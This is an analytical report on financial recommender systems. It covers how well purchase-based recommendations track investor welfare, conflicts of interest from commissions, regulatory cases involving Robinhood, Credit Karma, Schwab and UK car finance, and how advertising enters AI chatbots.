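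The researchers ran 12 algorithms at 61 dates, two weeks apart, from August 2019 to November 2021. One chose assets at random, three predicted returns from past prices, six relied on customers' past purchases, and two combined the outputs of the others. For each customer, the algorithms ranked assets the customer had not yet traded, and the researchers compared each algorithm's top ten with what happened over the next six months.

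They used a score called nDCG to measure how well the recommendations matched the customer's purchases. It gives more credit for purchased assets near the top of the list. The score is 0 if the customer bought none of the ten and 1 if the customer's purchases fill the list in the best possible order. The table shows six of the algorithms and the market average.

| Algorithm | Main data | Match with purchases | Monthly return | Volatility |
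|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Prices | 0.024 | 2.59% | 0.61 |
| Linear regression | Prices | 0.022 | 2.49% | 0.73 |
| Nearest neighbours | Purchases | 0.160 | 1.19% | 0.43 |
| Popularity | Purchases | 0.271 | 0.06% | 0.44 |
| LightGCN | Purchases | 0.340 | 0.04% | 0.50 |
| Random choice | None | 0.011 | 0.71% | 0.27 |
| Market average | – | – | 0.79% | 0.29 |

Of the 12 algorithms, LightGCN, which learns from the network of who bought what, was the best at predicting purchases, but its recommendations had the lowest returns. At their average rate, $10,000 would earn about $24 over six months, compared with $483 at the market average and $1,658 with the random forest. Choosing at random beat most of the algorithms that relied on purchases. The exception was the nearest-neighbour method, which beat the market by recommending what customers with similar portfolios bought.

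Across about 1.5 million combinations of customer, algorithm and date, the correlation between how closely recommendations matched customers' purchases and the monthly return was −0.13. This correlation was weak but statistically different from zero, and it ranged from −0.65 to 0.4 on individual dates. So predicting purchases accurately doesn't reliably lose people money, but that accuracy is no substitute for measuring returns.

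Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues attribute the negative correlation largely to customers' failure to beat the market. Customers' investments returned an average of 0.18% a month, while the average asset returned 0.43% by one of the paper's calculations and 0.79% by another. The medians were almost equal, at 0.136% for customers and 0.143% for assets, which suggests that customers trailed the market mainly because they missed the few big winners rather than because they picked losers.

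To test their explanation, the researchers replaced the real customers with synthetic ones who bought only from the 50 assets that would do best over the next six months. The correlation turned positive but reached only 0.13, so predicting customers' purchases is a weak guide to profit even when they have extraordinary foresight. For the real customers, whether they were beating the market at the time correctly predicted the sign of the correlation on about 85% of dates, while whether the market itself was rising predicted it only about half the time.

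Return is an incomplete measure of good advice, as Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't account for what the money is for, how much a customer puts into each asset or how much risk they can bear. The random forest's picks were more than twice as volatile as the average asset, so someone saving for a house deposit might sensibly refuse them. A customer who buys a government bond for safety lowers the average return across customers, even if the bond is what she needs.

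The data also leave out dividends and bond interest, and they come from one institution in a period that includes the Covid crash. The researchers could test returns over a year at most, but about 80% of customers held their investments for longer. Two of the three dates used to tune the algorithms also fall inside the test period, which may inflate the measured returns. These limitations are good reasons not to rely on the random forest to invest anyone's savings, but they do much less to support using purchases as a measure of good advice.

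### Inferring preferences from noisy choices

A more sophisticated approach is to infer the preferences behind people's choices and recommend whatever serves those preferences. *CONV-FINRE* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a test for language models based on this idea. Ten participants answered a questionnaire about their finances and attitude to risk. Each then made 23 decisions, for a total of 230, in a simulated market of ten US stocks with real prices from August and September 2025. For each decision, a language model reads a dialogue based on the participant's profile and earlier choices, recent market data, and recommendations from three artificial advisers, then ranks the ten stocks.

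Wang and colleagues compare the ranking with the stock the participant actually bought, and also with an estimate of what was best for that participant. The estimate uses this formula:

utility = mean return − *λ* × variance − *γ* × drawdown

Drawdown is the largest fall from a peak. All three measures are calculated from the previous seven days of prices and rescaled so that stocks are comparable. *λ* and *γ* represent how much the participant dislikes volatility and large falls, respectively. The researchers can't observe these values directly, but they assume that people tend to pick stocks with higher utility and make random errors. They then look for the values that make the participant's 23 choices most probable, with a small penalty for extreme values. This method is called inverse optimisation because it works backwards from decisions to the goal behind them.

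All seven language models scored between 0.92 and 0.97 for agreement with the utility ranking. A random order scores 0.73 and a perfect one scores 1. The models differed much more in how often they put the participant's actual choice first:

| Model | Agreement with estimated utility | Actual choice ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 29% |
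| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 50% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.92 | 54% |

XuanYuan3, which had extra training on financial text, predicted choices best. When Wang and colleagues gave the models the earlier conversation, agreement with utility rose for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Qwen3 model but fell for XuanYuan3 and Qwen2.5. The researchers call these two models behavioural overfitters because they copied noisy decisions instead of learning stable preferences.

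That may be right, but ten people and a narrow range of scores are weak evidence for a general trade-off. One of the three advisers also ranked stocks by the utility formula, so a model could do well by copying that adviser. The formula uses last week's average return as the expected return, which rewards following trends. Llama's rankings agreed almost equally with the utility adviser (0.74, where 1 means identical rankings) and with an adviser that favoured recent winners (0.73).

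The main difficulty is that Wang and colleagues consider people's choices too noisy to be the standard of good advice, but then derive their own standard from the same choices. This can work if the errors in those choices are random, since they then tend to cancel out, but not if people tend to err in the same direction.

Suppose a participant repeatedly chooses between a steady stock with a utility of 0 and a hot stock with a mean return of 1 and a variance of 1, in rescaled units. Ignore drawdown and the penalty for extreme values. On reflection, his *λ* is 2, so the hot stock's utility is 1 − 2 = −1 and he prefers the steady one. If his only errors were random, he would buy the hot stock 27% of the time. But rising prices excite him, and he buys it 73% of the time. The best-fitting *λ* is then 0, which gives the hot stock a utility of +1. The benchmark would treat his excitement as indifference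 to risk and mark down any model that recommended the steady stock.

Wang and colleagues did make one check using evidence other than choices. They gave participants a plain-language summary of their estimated attitude to risk, and participants rated its accuracy at 7.8 out of 9 on average. This is encouraging, but people readily agree with descriptions of themselves, and the paper reports no comparison with ratings of someone else's summary. A better check would be to ask participants to reconsider particular decisions after seeing the risks clearly, which is closer to the informed-choice account.

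### When the screen influences what people do

Errors are especially likely to be biased in one direction when an app steers everyone the same way. Zhu, He and Hu (2023), in *The Dark Side of Algorithms?*, studied this kind of steering on a large e-commerce platform that sold mutual funds. Anyone looking at a fund also saw the five funds of the same type with the highest returns over the past year. Employees told the researchers that the recommender was meant to encourage frequent trading, which increased the platform's profits.

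Funds ranked fourth and fifth were much like those ranked sixth and seventh, but only the first pair appeared on the list, so comparing the two pairs isolates the effect of being listed. In the transactions of 10,000 randomly sampled investors in 2015 and 2016, appearing on the list raised purchases by 3.4%. Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between fourth and fifth place, or between sixth and seventh, so the increase seems to come from the display rather than the ranking.

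The push raised purchases by 2.6% among the 8,508 investors with the lowest income, education and tolerance for risk, compared with 0.6% and 0.8% in the two more sophisticated groups. The less sophisticated investors also did less research before buying a listed fund, making about 54 clicks in the week before the purchase, compared with 62 for a fund that had just missed the list.

They also earned less on the listed funds, but by only 0.055 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day, going by the paper's formula. Over the average holding period of 3.3 months, that comes to roughly $5.50 on $10,000, which is far too little to support the paper's warning about growing wealth inequality. A more worrying result for designers is that the list increased purchases even though the listed funds were no better. A system trained on those purchases would learn to favour whatever its own list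 had promoted.

The losses can be much larger when many people respond to the same prompt by buying the same stock. In *Attention‐Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied users of Robinhood, whose app had a "Top Mover" list of stocks with big price changes. These users were more likely than other retail investors to trade stocks that were attracting attention. During Robinhood outages, trading fell disproportionately in those stocks. The researchers attribute the users' attention-driven trading partly to inexperience and partly to the app's features.

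The stocks that Robinhood users bought most heavily each day returned 4.7% less than normal, on average, over the next 20 days. UC Davis' *What Effect is Brokerage Robinhood Having on Stock Market?* puts the reversal after the most extreme herding episodes at 9% and adds that short-sellers, who profit when prices fall, bet against the same stocks. These are returns on stocks, not on users' accounts, so a user who sold quickly may have escaped the loss. But a recommender that ranked stocks by the day's purchases would have put these stocks at the top just before they fell.

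Experiments can separate the effect of an app's features from the effect of who chooses to use it. The Ontario Securities Commission, the province's market regulator, tested two features by giving 2,430 participants $10,000 each in play money to trade stocks in a simulated app (OSC, 2022). It found that participants who received points for buying and selling made 39% more trades than the control group. It also found that showing other participants a list of the most-traded stocks made them 14% more likely to trade those stocks.

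The points gave participants no information about any stock, so the extra trades can't have been better informed. If the objective were the number of trades, the points would still count as a 39% improvement. Because participants traded with play money, the trial could measure changes in behaviour but not real losses. The regulator's concern rests on other evidence that frequent trading usually reduces returns. The OSC's *Gamification Revisited*, which reports a follow-up experiment, encourages firms to test how such features affect their users' outcomes as well as their behaviour.

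In December 2020, Massachusetts's securities regulator filed a complaint accusing Robinhood of using game-like design, including on-screen confetti, and lists of popular stocks to encourage inexperienced customers to trade often. Robinhood agreed in January 2024 to pay $7.5 million to settle. The complaint shows that the regulator saw the pursuit of engagement as a possible breach of a broker's duties, but the settlement does not measure what customers lost.

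A case about credit shows more clearly how clicks can fail to reflect welfare. Credit Karma, a US company that shows people their credit scores and recommends financial products, told some users that they were "pre-approved" for credit offers. In September 2022, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, announced a complaint alleging that, for many of these offers, lenders turned down almost a third of applicants. An application can lead to a hard inquiry on a person's credit file, which may lower their score. A rejected applicant could therefore be worse off than someone who had ignored the offer.

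According to the FTC, Credit Karma ran A/B tests, which show different versions of a screen to different users, and found that more people clicked when an offer said "pre-approved" than when it said they had "excellent" odds of approval. The second wording was closer to the truth, but the first would win a test judged by clicks, even if nobody at the company meant to mislead anyone.

Credit Karma disputed the allegations but agreed to pay $3 million and stop making deceptive claims of this kind. Its users presumably clicked because they wanted a card, so their clicks did reveal a preference. But they wanted the certain approval that the label promised, and many had only a chance of approval. Comparing applications with approvals would have exposed the difference.

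### What providers can still learn from behaviour

Behaviour is still worth recording. A recommendation helps only if the person acts on it, which is why we multiplied each gain in the $4,000 card debt example by the chance of acceptance. Past purchases can also reveal preferences that a questionnaire misses, such as a refusal to own tobacco shares. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that engagement is a good guide to welfare for some kinds of content. In their model, system 2 always decides whether to open the app, so that decision is better evidence of welfare than time spent in the app.

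Some recent systems therefore combine purchases with returns. In *Impact of Expert-Following Strategies in Financial Asset Recommendation*, Unno, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) use the same Greek data to identify the customers whose portfolios had grown most. They then recommend assets by scoring how often those customers bought each one, with more weight on the best performers.

When the recommendations followed the top 5% of customers, the ten highest-scoring assets returned an average of 24.6% over the next six months, compared with 8.0% for the market and 10.0% for the ten most popular assets. The list also matched customers' later purchases nearly as well as the popularity list did, with a score of 0.176 against 0.201. So a recommender can both earn high returns and predict purchases well. The nearest-neighbour method had also predicted purchases fairly well, but it beat the market by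 a smaller margin.

The high return came with a lot of risk. The Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's return with its volatility, was 1.19 for the expert list and 3.33 for the market average. Customers with the best past returns may simply have held risky assets while prices were rising. Unno and colleagues also assume that trading is free. Their ten evaluation periods overlap heavily and all start after the Covid crash of March 2020, so the evidence is weaker than their significance tests suggest.

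Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Investor and Market Behavior for Financial Recommendations*, build both goals into the training of a language model. They label an asset as desirable only if the customer bought it within the next 180 days and it rose over the same period. Their best version included a desirable asset among its three recommendations in 37% of cases, well ahead of the older methods they compared it with, including several that Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues tested.

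But that version's prompt included nothing about the customer or recent prices. When the researchers added the customer's transaction history, the model's score fell from 37% to 26%. With both the history and the prices, it scored 5%, probably because such a small model handles long prompts poorly. The first drop could be chance, given the number of cases, but nothing here suggests that the customer's history helped. The model may just have learned during training which assets were popular and tended to rise.

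Combining the two signals also does not solve the counterfactual problem. The customers in the Greek data bought their assets without advice from this system, so recommending a profitable fund that a customer bought anyway would have added nothing, yet it is labelled a success. A profitable fund that she had never heard of is labelled a failure because she didn't buy it. The balance transfer that would have saved a cardholder $840 would also be labelled a failure if she didn't know it existed.

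## Commissions and in-house products

A provider that trains its recommender on purchases can mislead customers without meaning to, and if it earns more from some products than from others, it also has a motive to mislead them. In the $4,000 card debt example, the provider earned $400 when a customer took the loan and $150 when she took the balance transfer, which was far better for her.

That difference in pay creates a conflict of interest as soon as the provider signs the two contracts, even if it always puts the balance transfer first. The conflict may lead to steering, where the provider moves people towards the loan because it pays more.

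A conflict of interest is different from an error. A site that earns the same fee on every card but ranks them by out-of-date interest rates will make some bad recommendations and gain nothing from them. Such mistakes should favour expensive products about as often as cheap ones, whereas steering tends to favour the products that pay the provider most. A conflict is also different from harm. A borrower who takes a sensible loan and then loses her job may end up worse off even though nobody steered her. A customer who was steered may still gain something, as did the borrower who saved $40 by taking the 18% loan.

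A Ford salesman has an interest in recommending Fords, but his customers know that and don't expect him to tell them about Toyotas. Such an interest matters more when people rely on the provider to judge what suits them, as a site invites them to do when it calls its list "the best cards for you". A bank that recommends its own savings account falls between these cases, because customers know whose app they are using but may still take a personalised suggestion as advice.

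### Why a well-informed seller recommends too much

*Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) shows that a firm can profit from bad recommendations even when its customers are not gullible and no commission favours the wrong product. In the paper's basic model, one firm sells one product, and customers know exactly how often the firm recommends it to the wrong people.

Customers are either flexible or picky. Flexible customers all value the product equally, while picky customers value it highly if it matches their needs and very little if it doesn't. The firm can tell which picky customers the product matches, but those customers can't tell until they have bought it. The firm must also charge flexible and picky customers the same price for the same purchase.

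The following numbers are invented but fit the model. The product costs the firm $75 to supply. It is worth $90 to each of 240 flexible customers, $110 to each of 30 well-matched picky customers and $30 to each of 30 badly matched ones.

Suppose the firm recommends honestly and charges $90. It sells to 270 people, makes $15 on each and earns $4,050. The well-matched picky customers gain $20 each, or $600 in total. The firm would like that $600 for itself, but if it raises the price, the flexible customers will leave.

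So the firm also recommends the product to 10 of the badly matched customers. A picky customer who receives a recommendation now has a 75% chance of a good match, which makes the product worth 0.75 × $110 + 0.25 × $30 = $90 to her on average. She is still just willing to buy. The firm sells to 280 people and earns $4,200.

The extra $150 of profit costs customers $600, because ten people each pay $90 for something worth $30 to them. The firm stops at ten because any more would make the average value less than the price, and picky customers would stop following its recommendations. In general, the share of badly matched customers who get a recommendation is:

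(value of a good match − value to flexible customers) / (value to flexible customers − value of a bad match)

Here that is 20/60, or a third.

With these numbers, inflating recommendations is profitable only if picky customers make up no more than two-thirds of the market. If everyone were picky, the firm would recommend honestly and charge $110. It would also recommend honestly if it could charge each group a different price, but it would then keep the whole benefit for itself.

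Peitz and Sobolev extend the result to an intermediary, such as a comparison site, that makes the recommendations and charges the seller a fee. They find that a rule requiring honest recommendations can raise or lower welfare. To see how it can lower welfare in the basic model, suppose 162 of the 300 customers are picky, and the firm has a second sales channel that offers no recommendations and costs each buyer $10 in inconvenience. If the law forbids inflated recommendations, the firm profits most by charging picky customers $110 in the main channel and sending flexible ones to the second channel at $80. Nobody gets a bad match, but the inconvenience wastes $1,380, more than the $1,215 that bad matches wasted before, and customers gain nothing with or without the law.

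It is generous to the firm to assume that customers know its policy, because few people know how a finance app chooses whom to show a loan. If picky customers believed that every recommendation was honest, the firm could recommend the product to all 30 badly matched people, at least until customers learned otherwise.

### Commission against the risk of being caught

In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani model an adviser who has some information about which of two products suits a customer but isn't certain. The adviser earns a commission on whichever product the customer takes, but suffers if it turns out to be unsuitable, perhaps through a fine, a refund, lost business or a bad conscience.

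Let *w* be that cost, and let *p* be the probability that the better-paid product is the right one. In simplified form, the adviser recommends the better-paid product when:

*p* > 1/2 − (difference in commission)/(2*w*)

An unbiased adviser would recommend it only when *p* was above 1/2. In the card debt example, the loan paid $250 more than the balance transfer, which gives these thresholds:

| Cost of an unsuitable recommendation (*w*) | Adviser recommends the loan if its chance of being right is above |
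|---|---|
| $250 | 0% |
| $500 | 25% |
| $1,000 | 37.5% |
| $5,000 | 47.5% |

When *w* is $500, the adviser recommends the loan even if the balance transfer has a 70% chance of suiting the customer better. When *w* is $250 or less, the adviser always recommends the loan, so the customer learns nothing from the recommendation.

The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the penalty. If customers and regulators notice only one unsuitable recommendation in 20, a $5,000 penalty gives a *w* of $250. A human adviser's conscience adds to *w* even when nobody would notice the recommendation. Ranking software has no equivalent unless the provider lowers the scores of unsuitable products, and the formula Capital One's team published has no term that does this.

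Inderst and Ottaviani also see some benefits in commissions. When product makers compete for an adviser's recommendation, the one with lower costs can afford to pay more, so commissions may direct customers to products that are cheaper to supply. In *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), they add that commissions can motivate an adviser to find out what a customer needs, provided customers are wary of the adviser's motives. If customers naively believe the advice is unbiased, product makers can use high prices and high commissions to exploit them.

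Most respondents to the FCA's April 2026 survey worried that AI would favour companies over them, but general suspicion isn't enough to judge how far to discount a particular recommendation.

### How far the rankings differ in practice

These models show that a conflict can distort recommendations, but the size of the distortion depends on the market. The most detailed estimate, in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022), uses hotel searches on the travel site Expedia from November 2012 to June 2013. Expedia listed the hotels in random order in about 30% of searches, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of its quality.

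Greminger fitted a model of how people scroll, click and book, then used it to simulate the effects of different rankings. A single ranking worked for both consumer welfare and the number of bookings, because the two goals required nearly the same order. The table compares each ranking with a random one.

| | Expedia's own ranking | Ranking for welfare and bookings | Ranking for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
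| Revenue | +1.4% | +5.9% | +10.5% |
| Number of bookings | +1.8% | +12.1% | +9.8% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.4% | −5.5% | +0.7% |
| Consumer's gain, among those who book | $2.15 | $12.20 | $9.30 |

Ranking hotels for revenue gave consumers about three-quarters of the gain they got from the welfare ranking, and was much better for them than Expedia's own ranking. Hotels that people like gain the most bookings from a higher position. An expensive hotel that nobody books pays no commission, so a platform that wants revenue has a reason to put the hotels people like near the top.

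Other economists have found more conflict between revenue and consumer welfare in the same data. Ursu (2018) found that ranking by what consumers valued lowered revenue in three of four destinations, and Compiani and colleagues (2024) found that ranking for revenue substantially harmed consumers. These economists assumed that shoppers know everything on the list but find lower entries more trouble to open. Greminger assumes that shoppers who stop scrolling never discover the rest. This assumption more accurately reproduces how bookings fall further down the list, which is a good reason to prefer it.

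There are also good reasons not to extend the result to loans. Greminger assumes that the platform earns the same percentage on every hotel, and notes that if some products pay the platform more, the trade-off depends on how good those products are for consumers. In the card debt example, the product that paid the highest commission was a poor one, and ranking by commission lost 96% of the expected consumer gain.

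The study also infers how much people value hotels from what they click and book. This is the choice account of welfare again, and under it a ranking that increases bookings is likely to look good for consumers. That inference may be reasonable for hotels, where shoppers can see the price and the reviews, but less so for a loan whose borrower doesn't know that she qualifies for a cheaper one.

Evidence from film recommendations is more mixed. *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with a video-on-demand service that randomly varied film prices and where it recommended the films on the television screen. Customers were less sensitive to price when a film was in a prominent place, so a firm could charge more for it there.

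Zhang and colleagues used these responses to simulate several recommenders. The one that maximised profit left customers with less consumer surplus (the difference between what people would have paid and what they did pay) than the one that maximised welfare, but no less than several systems in common use. The study covered films, where the stakes are lower than in finance, but it suggests that a recommender built for profit should be compared with the systems it would replace as well as with an ideal one.

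### A comparison site and a robo-adviser

Most of the evidence in consumer finance comes from regulators. LendEDU, a US comparison site for student loans, personal loans and credit cards, told visitors that its information was objective and unbiased. In February 2020, the FTC alleged that companies could pay the site for higher rankings and better ratings, and that most reviews of the site on an outside platform came from employees, relatives, friends and other associates.

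LendEDU's operators agreed to pay $350,000 to settle the FTC's case. The FTC did not estimate how much more borrowers paid because of the rankings, and some of the lenders that paid may have deserved their positions. The case resembles the simplest version of the problem, in which a site sells its rankings. A site could get the same result without adjusting rankings by hand by adding each product's commission to its score.

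Schwab's robo-adviser shows how a conflict of interest can affect a recommendation even when no outside company pays for it. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, run by subsidiaries of the US broker Charles Schwab, charged no advisory fee. It held part of each client's money as cash at Schwab's own bank. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients.

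According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients between March 2015 and November 2018 that its robo-adviser sought optimal returns and used a disciplined method to set the amount of cash in their portfolios. The Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, found that Schwab's own analysis showed the cash would leave clients with less money under most market conditions, even at the same level of risk. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022) reports that the cash made up between 6% and 29.4% of client assets.

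This works as a hidden fee. Suppose a client has $100,000 with the robo-adviser, which keeps 15% of it in cash at 0.2% interest, while equally safe government bonds pay 2%. The client loses 1.8% of $15,000, or $270 a year, equivalent to an annual fee of 0.27% on the whole account. If the bank lends the cash at 3%, it earns $420 a year after paying the client's interest but before its other costs. The client might reasonably accept this instead of an advisory fee, but only if she knows about it.

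Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay about $52 million in surrendered gains and interest, plus a $135 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. These sums don't measure what clients lost. In the *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* (2022), the company said the SEC had acknowledged in its order that Schwab addressed the matters years earlier.

A recommender can favour the provider even if its optimiser works perfectly, because a manager may have already fixed how much cash every portfolio must hold. An auditor who checked only the formula for choosing funds would miss this conflict of interest.

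### Car loans priced by the dealer

In UK motor finance, the conflict affected a product's price as well as the choice of product. Most car buyers who need a loan get it through the dealer, and the lender pays the dealer a commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could set the customer's interest rate and earned more commission for a higher rate. The FCA banned these arrangements from January 2021.

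The customer could therefore get the right kind of loan from a suitable lender and still pay too much. The FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026) bases its estimate of customers' losses on 17% of the annual interest rate they paid for loans from April 2014 onwards, and 21% for earlier loans. For someone who borrowed £10,000 over four years at 10%, a 17% cut would lower the rate to 8.3% and, by ordinary loan arithmetic, save about £360 in interest.

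Customers challenged the commissions in court, and three linked cases, *Hopcraft*, *Johnson* and *Wrench*, reached the UK Supreme Court (Macfarlanes, *Motor finance redress*). On 1 August 2025, the court ruled that the dealers had not owed their customers a duty of loyalty. The court saw a dealer as a seller pursuing its own interests, which buyers could be expected to know. This is close to the distinction between ordinary selling and advice.

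But the court upheld Marcus Johnson's separate claim that his relationship with the lender was unfair. The commission on his loan was 25% of the amount he borrowed and 55% of the total cost of credit. Nobody had told him clearly that the dealer had agreed to offer the lender first refusal on its customers' loans.

The FCA then designed a compensation scheme for loans taken out between April 2007 and November 2024. A customer qualifies if nobody clearly disclosed at least one of the following:

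- The dealer set the interest rate to earn more commission.
- The commission was at least 39% of the total cost of credit and 10% of the loan.
- The dealer worked with only one lender or gave one lender first refusal, unless the lender had visible links with the car's manufacturer and the dealer.

The scheme treats commissions of £120 or less on older loans, and £150 or less on newer ones, as too small to have influenced anyone. In certain cases, even where there was a conflict of interest, a lender can also avoid paying if it proves that the customer lost nothing, for example because no better deal was available.

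Most customers would get the average of the commission and the estimated loss, plus interest. If the £10,000 loan had generated a £600 commission, the borrower would get about £480 before interest. The scheme caps payments in about a third of cases. The FCA says about 90,000 people whose cases closely resemble Johnson's would get the whole commission back.

12.1 million agreements qualify, with an average payment of about £830. If three-quarters of those eligible claim, lenders will pay £7.5 billion in compensation. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) puts the total bill to firms at £9.1 billion, including £1.6 billion of other costs. These figures do not isolate what steering cost borrowers, because the payments include interest and part of the commission, and some loans qualify for reasons other than the dealer's control of the rate.

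As of late 2026, lenders didn't have to pay anything under the scheme. Three lenders and a consumer group, Consumer Voice, challenged it, and the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court, suspended parts of it on 2 July. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027 (Wraight, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*, 2026). If the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, the FCA expects payments to begin in 2027 (*Motor finance scheme partially suspended*, 2026). If the tribunal rejects it, customers may have to pursue complaints individually.

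The size of the loss is in dispute. Law360's *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027* reports that the tribunal will allow expert evidence and require the regulator to disclose more about its calculations. In November, the FCA admitted that it had put some loan agreements in the wrong category. *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the error could change average compensation by less than £10 and that the regulator asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers. The error affects the 17% figure, so some people might have received too little, according to *£10 error could delay car finance scandal compensation for millions of drivers* (Jervis, 2026).

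The correction is small, but it shows that even a regulator with access to lenders' records finds it hard to work out what a customer would have paid without the conflict. The same difficulty would arise each time a recommender chose or negotiated an interest rate.

### Mystery shoppers and human advisers

Court cases and settlements concern the firms that regulators catch, which may not be typical. Audit studies avoid this problem by sending trained people to pose as ordinary customers and record the advice they get.

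*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar, 2017) studies life insurance agents in India. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance combines cover with saving and has much higher premiums, so it earns the agent far more commission. In that market, a customer could do better by buying term insurance and putting the difference in premiums in a savings account.

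The agents overwhelmingly recommended the worse product. They also went along with customers' mistaken beliefs about which policy was suitable, and seemed more interested in the premium the customer could pay than in the cover the family needed.

When India began to require agents to disclose their commission on one type of policy, the agents shifted towards other policies that paid well and had no such requirement. Honest belief can hardly explain this shift, since the policies were no better or worse for customers than before. The researchers also found some signs that competition between agents improved the advice.

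Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent auditors with different investment portfolios to US financial advisers for *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012). Some portfolios reflected mistakes an adviser could profit from, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Another held low-cost index funds that spread money across the whole market, which was already close to what many economists would recommend.

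The advisers often encouraged clients to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds, which charge more because a manager picks the investments, even on clients who already held the low-cost portfolio. This advice was in the advisers' financial interest and probably made many clients worse off. But the visits couldn't show whether the advisers knew that, because someone who sincerely believes in active management would give the same advice.

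### Advisers who follow their own advice

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examines the personal investments of a large sample of Canadian advisers to find out what they believe. If advisers recommended expensive funds only for the commission, we would expect them to keep their own money in cheaper ones.

Most of the advisers invested for themselves much as their clients did. They traded often, chased returns, bought expensive actively managed funds and failed to diversify. After fees, advisers and clients both trailed the market benchmark by about 3% a year. The advisers kept investing the same way after they left the industry, which suggests they weren't holding bad portfolios just to reassure their clients.

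This is strong evidence that many advisers believe in what they recommend, but weaker evidence that their pay is harmless. Firms that sell expensive funds may hire people who already like such funds, or train new advisers to like them, and commissions reward advisers who never question the funds. The Indian agents, by contrast, changed their recommendations when the disclosure rules changed. Sincere mistakes and steering probably both occur, in proportions that differ between markets.

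A recommender trained on advisers' records can learn to favour high-fee funds even if its provider earns no commission. Suppose a provider trains a system on thousands of past recommendations to predict what an experienced adviser would suggest to each client. The provider charges a flat subscription and earns no commission, so it has no financial reason to favour any fund. It also deletes every commission from the data. If the advisers usually chose funds with a 2.4% annual fee, the system will still learn to choose those funds.

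Recommending a high-fee fund could cost the client a lot of money. If investments earn 6% a year before fees, $100,000 grows to about $203,000 over 20 years in a fund that charges 2.4%, compared with $309,000 in one that charges 0.2%. An auditor looking for payments to the provider would find none, and the advisers might give only sincere opinions when interviewed.

Records shaped by commissions also bias the systems trained on them. A system trained to reproduce the interest rates that UK car dealers set before 2021 would learn to overcharge borrowers, even if its provider received no commission. A provider that removes the conflict of interest from its business therefore still has to check its training data for the conflict's effects, by comparing past recommendations with the cheaper or better products that were available to the same customers.

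## Chatbots that recommend products for a sponsor

Training data shaped by past commissions can bias any recommender. In a chatbot, the provider's instructions and the product data it receives during a conversation can also introduce bias.

### Where a language model's objective sits

A language model gets its general habits from training, which begins with learning to predict text, including a lot of marketing. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward certain answers, often the ones human raters prefer. A rater can tell whether an answer about loans is clear and polite, but rarely whether it would leave a borrower better off a year later. Rater approval is therefore a proxy for consumer welfare with much the same weakness as clicks. A provider could also reward answers that lead to sales, and outsiders would struggle to detect this because there is no formula to inspect.

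The provider writes its instructions to the model in the system prompt, which users normally don't see. It can instruct the model in one sentence to favour a particular lender. An auditor with access can read that sentence, but the provider can change it overnight.

Product data includes search results and lists of offers that other software passes to the model. Even a model trained perfectly to maximise the consumer's gain could miss the balance transfer that saves a cardholder $840 if the list of offers left it out.

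Some of this data already contains ads. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to call outside tools. Only 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, but just 9.3% of the 6,499 ads checked carried an explicit sponsored label. Even a labelled ad reaches the model as text, so users learn about the sponsorship only if the model passes the label on.

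### Ads below the answer

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began showing ads in the chatbot in February 2026. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, collected what the main companies stated about ads as of May:

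| Service | The company's stated position |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads appear below answers for some users of the free and cheapest plans, and do not influence the answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads appear below the answer, with an explanation of how they relate to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads appear above or below the AI summary and, in some markets, within it |
| Perplexity | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
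| Claude | No ads, and no advertiser influence on answers |

Keeping ads out of the answer doesn't remove the conflict of interest. OpenAI charges advertisers for views or clicks, so it earns more when people click. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* tells advertisers that the system selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes". "Outcomes" presumably means results for the advertiser, such as clicks and sales. OpenAI earns the same from a click on a loan ad whether or not the loan suits the borrower.

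Outsiders also can't easily check that the answers are independent of advertisers. Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of ads in a working chatbot, which found that ChatGPT displays them below its answers and separate from the text. To find out whether advertisers influence the answers, an auditor would also have to vary who pays and see whether the answers change. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users cannot check this for themselves without access to the training data and methods. None of this is evidence that OpenAI has tilted any answers.

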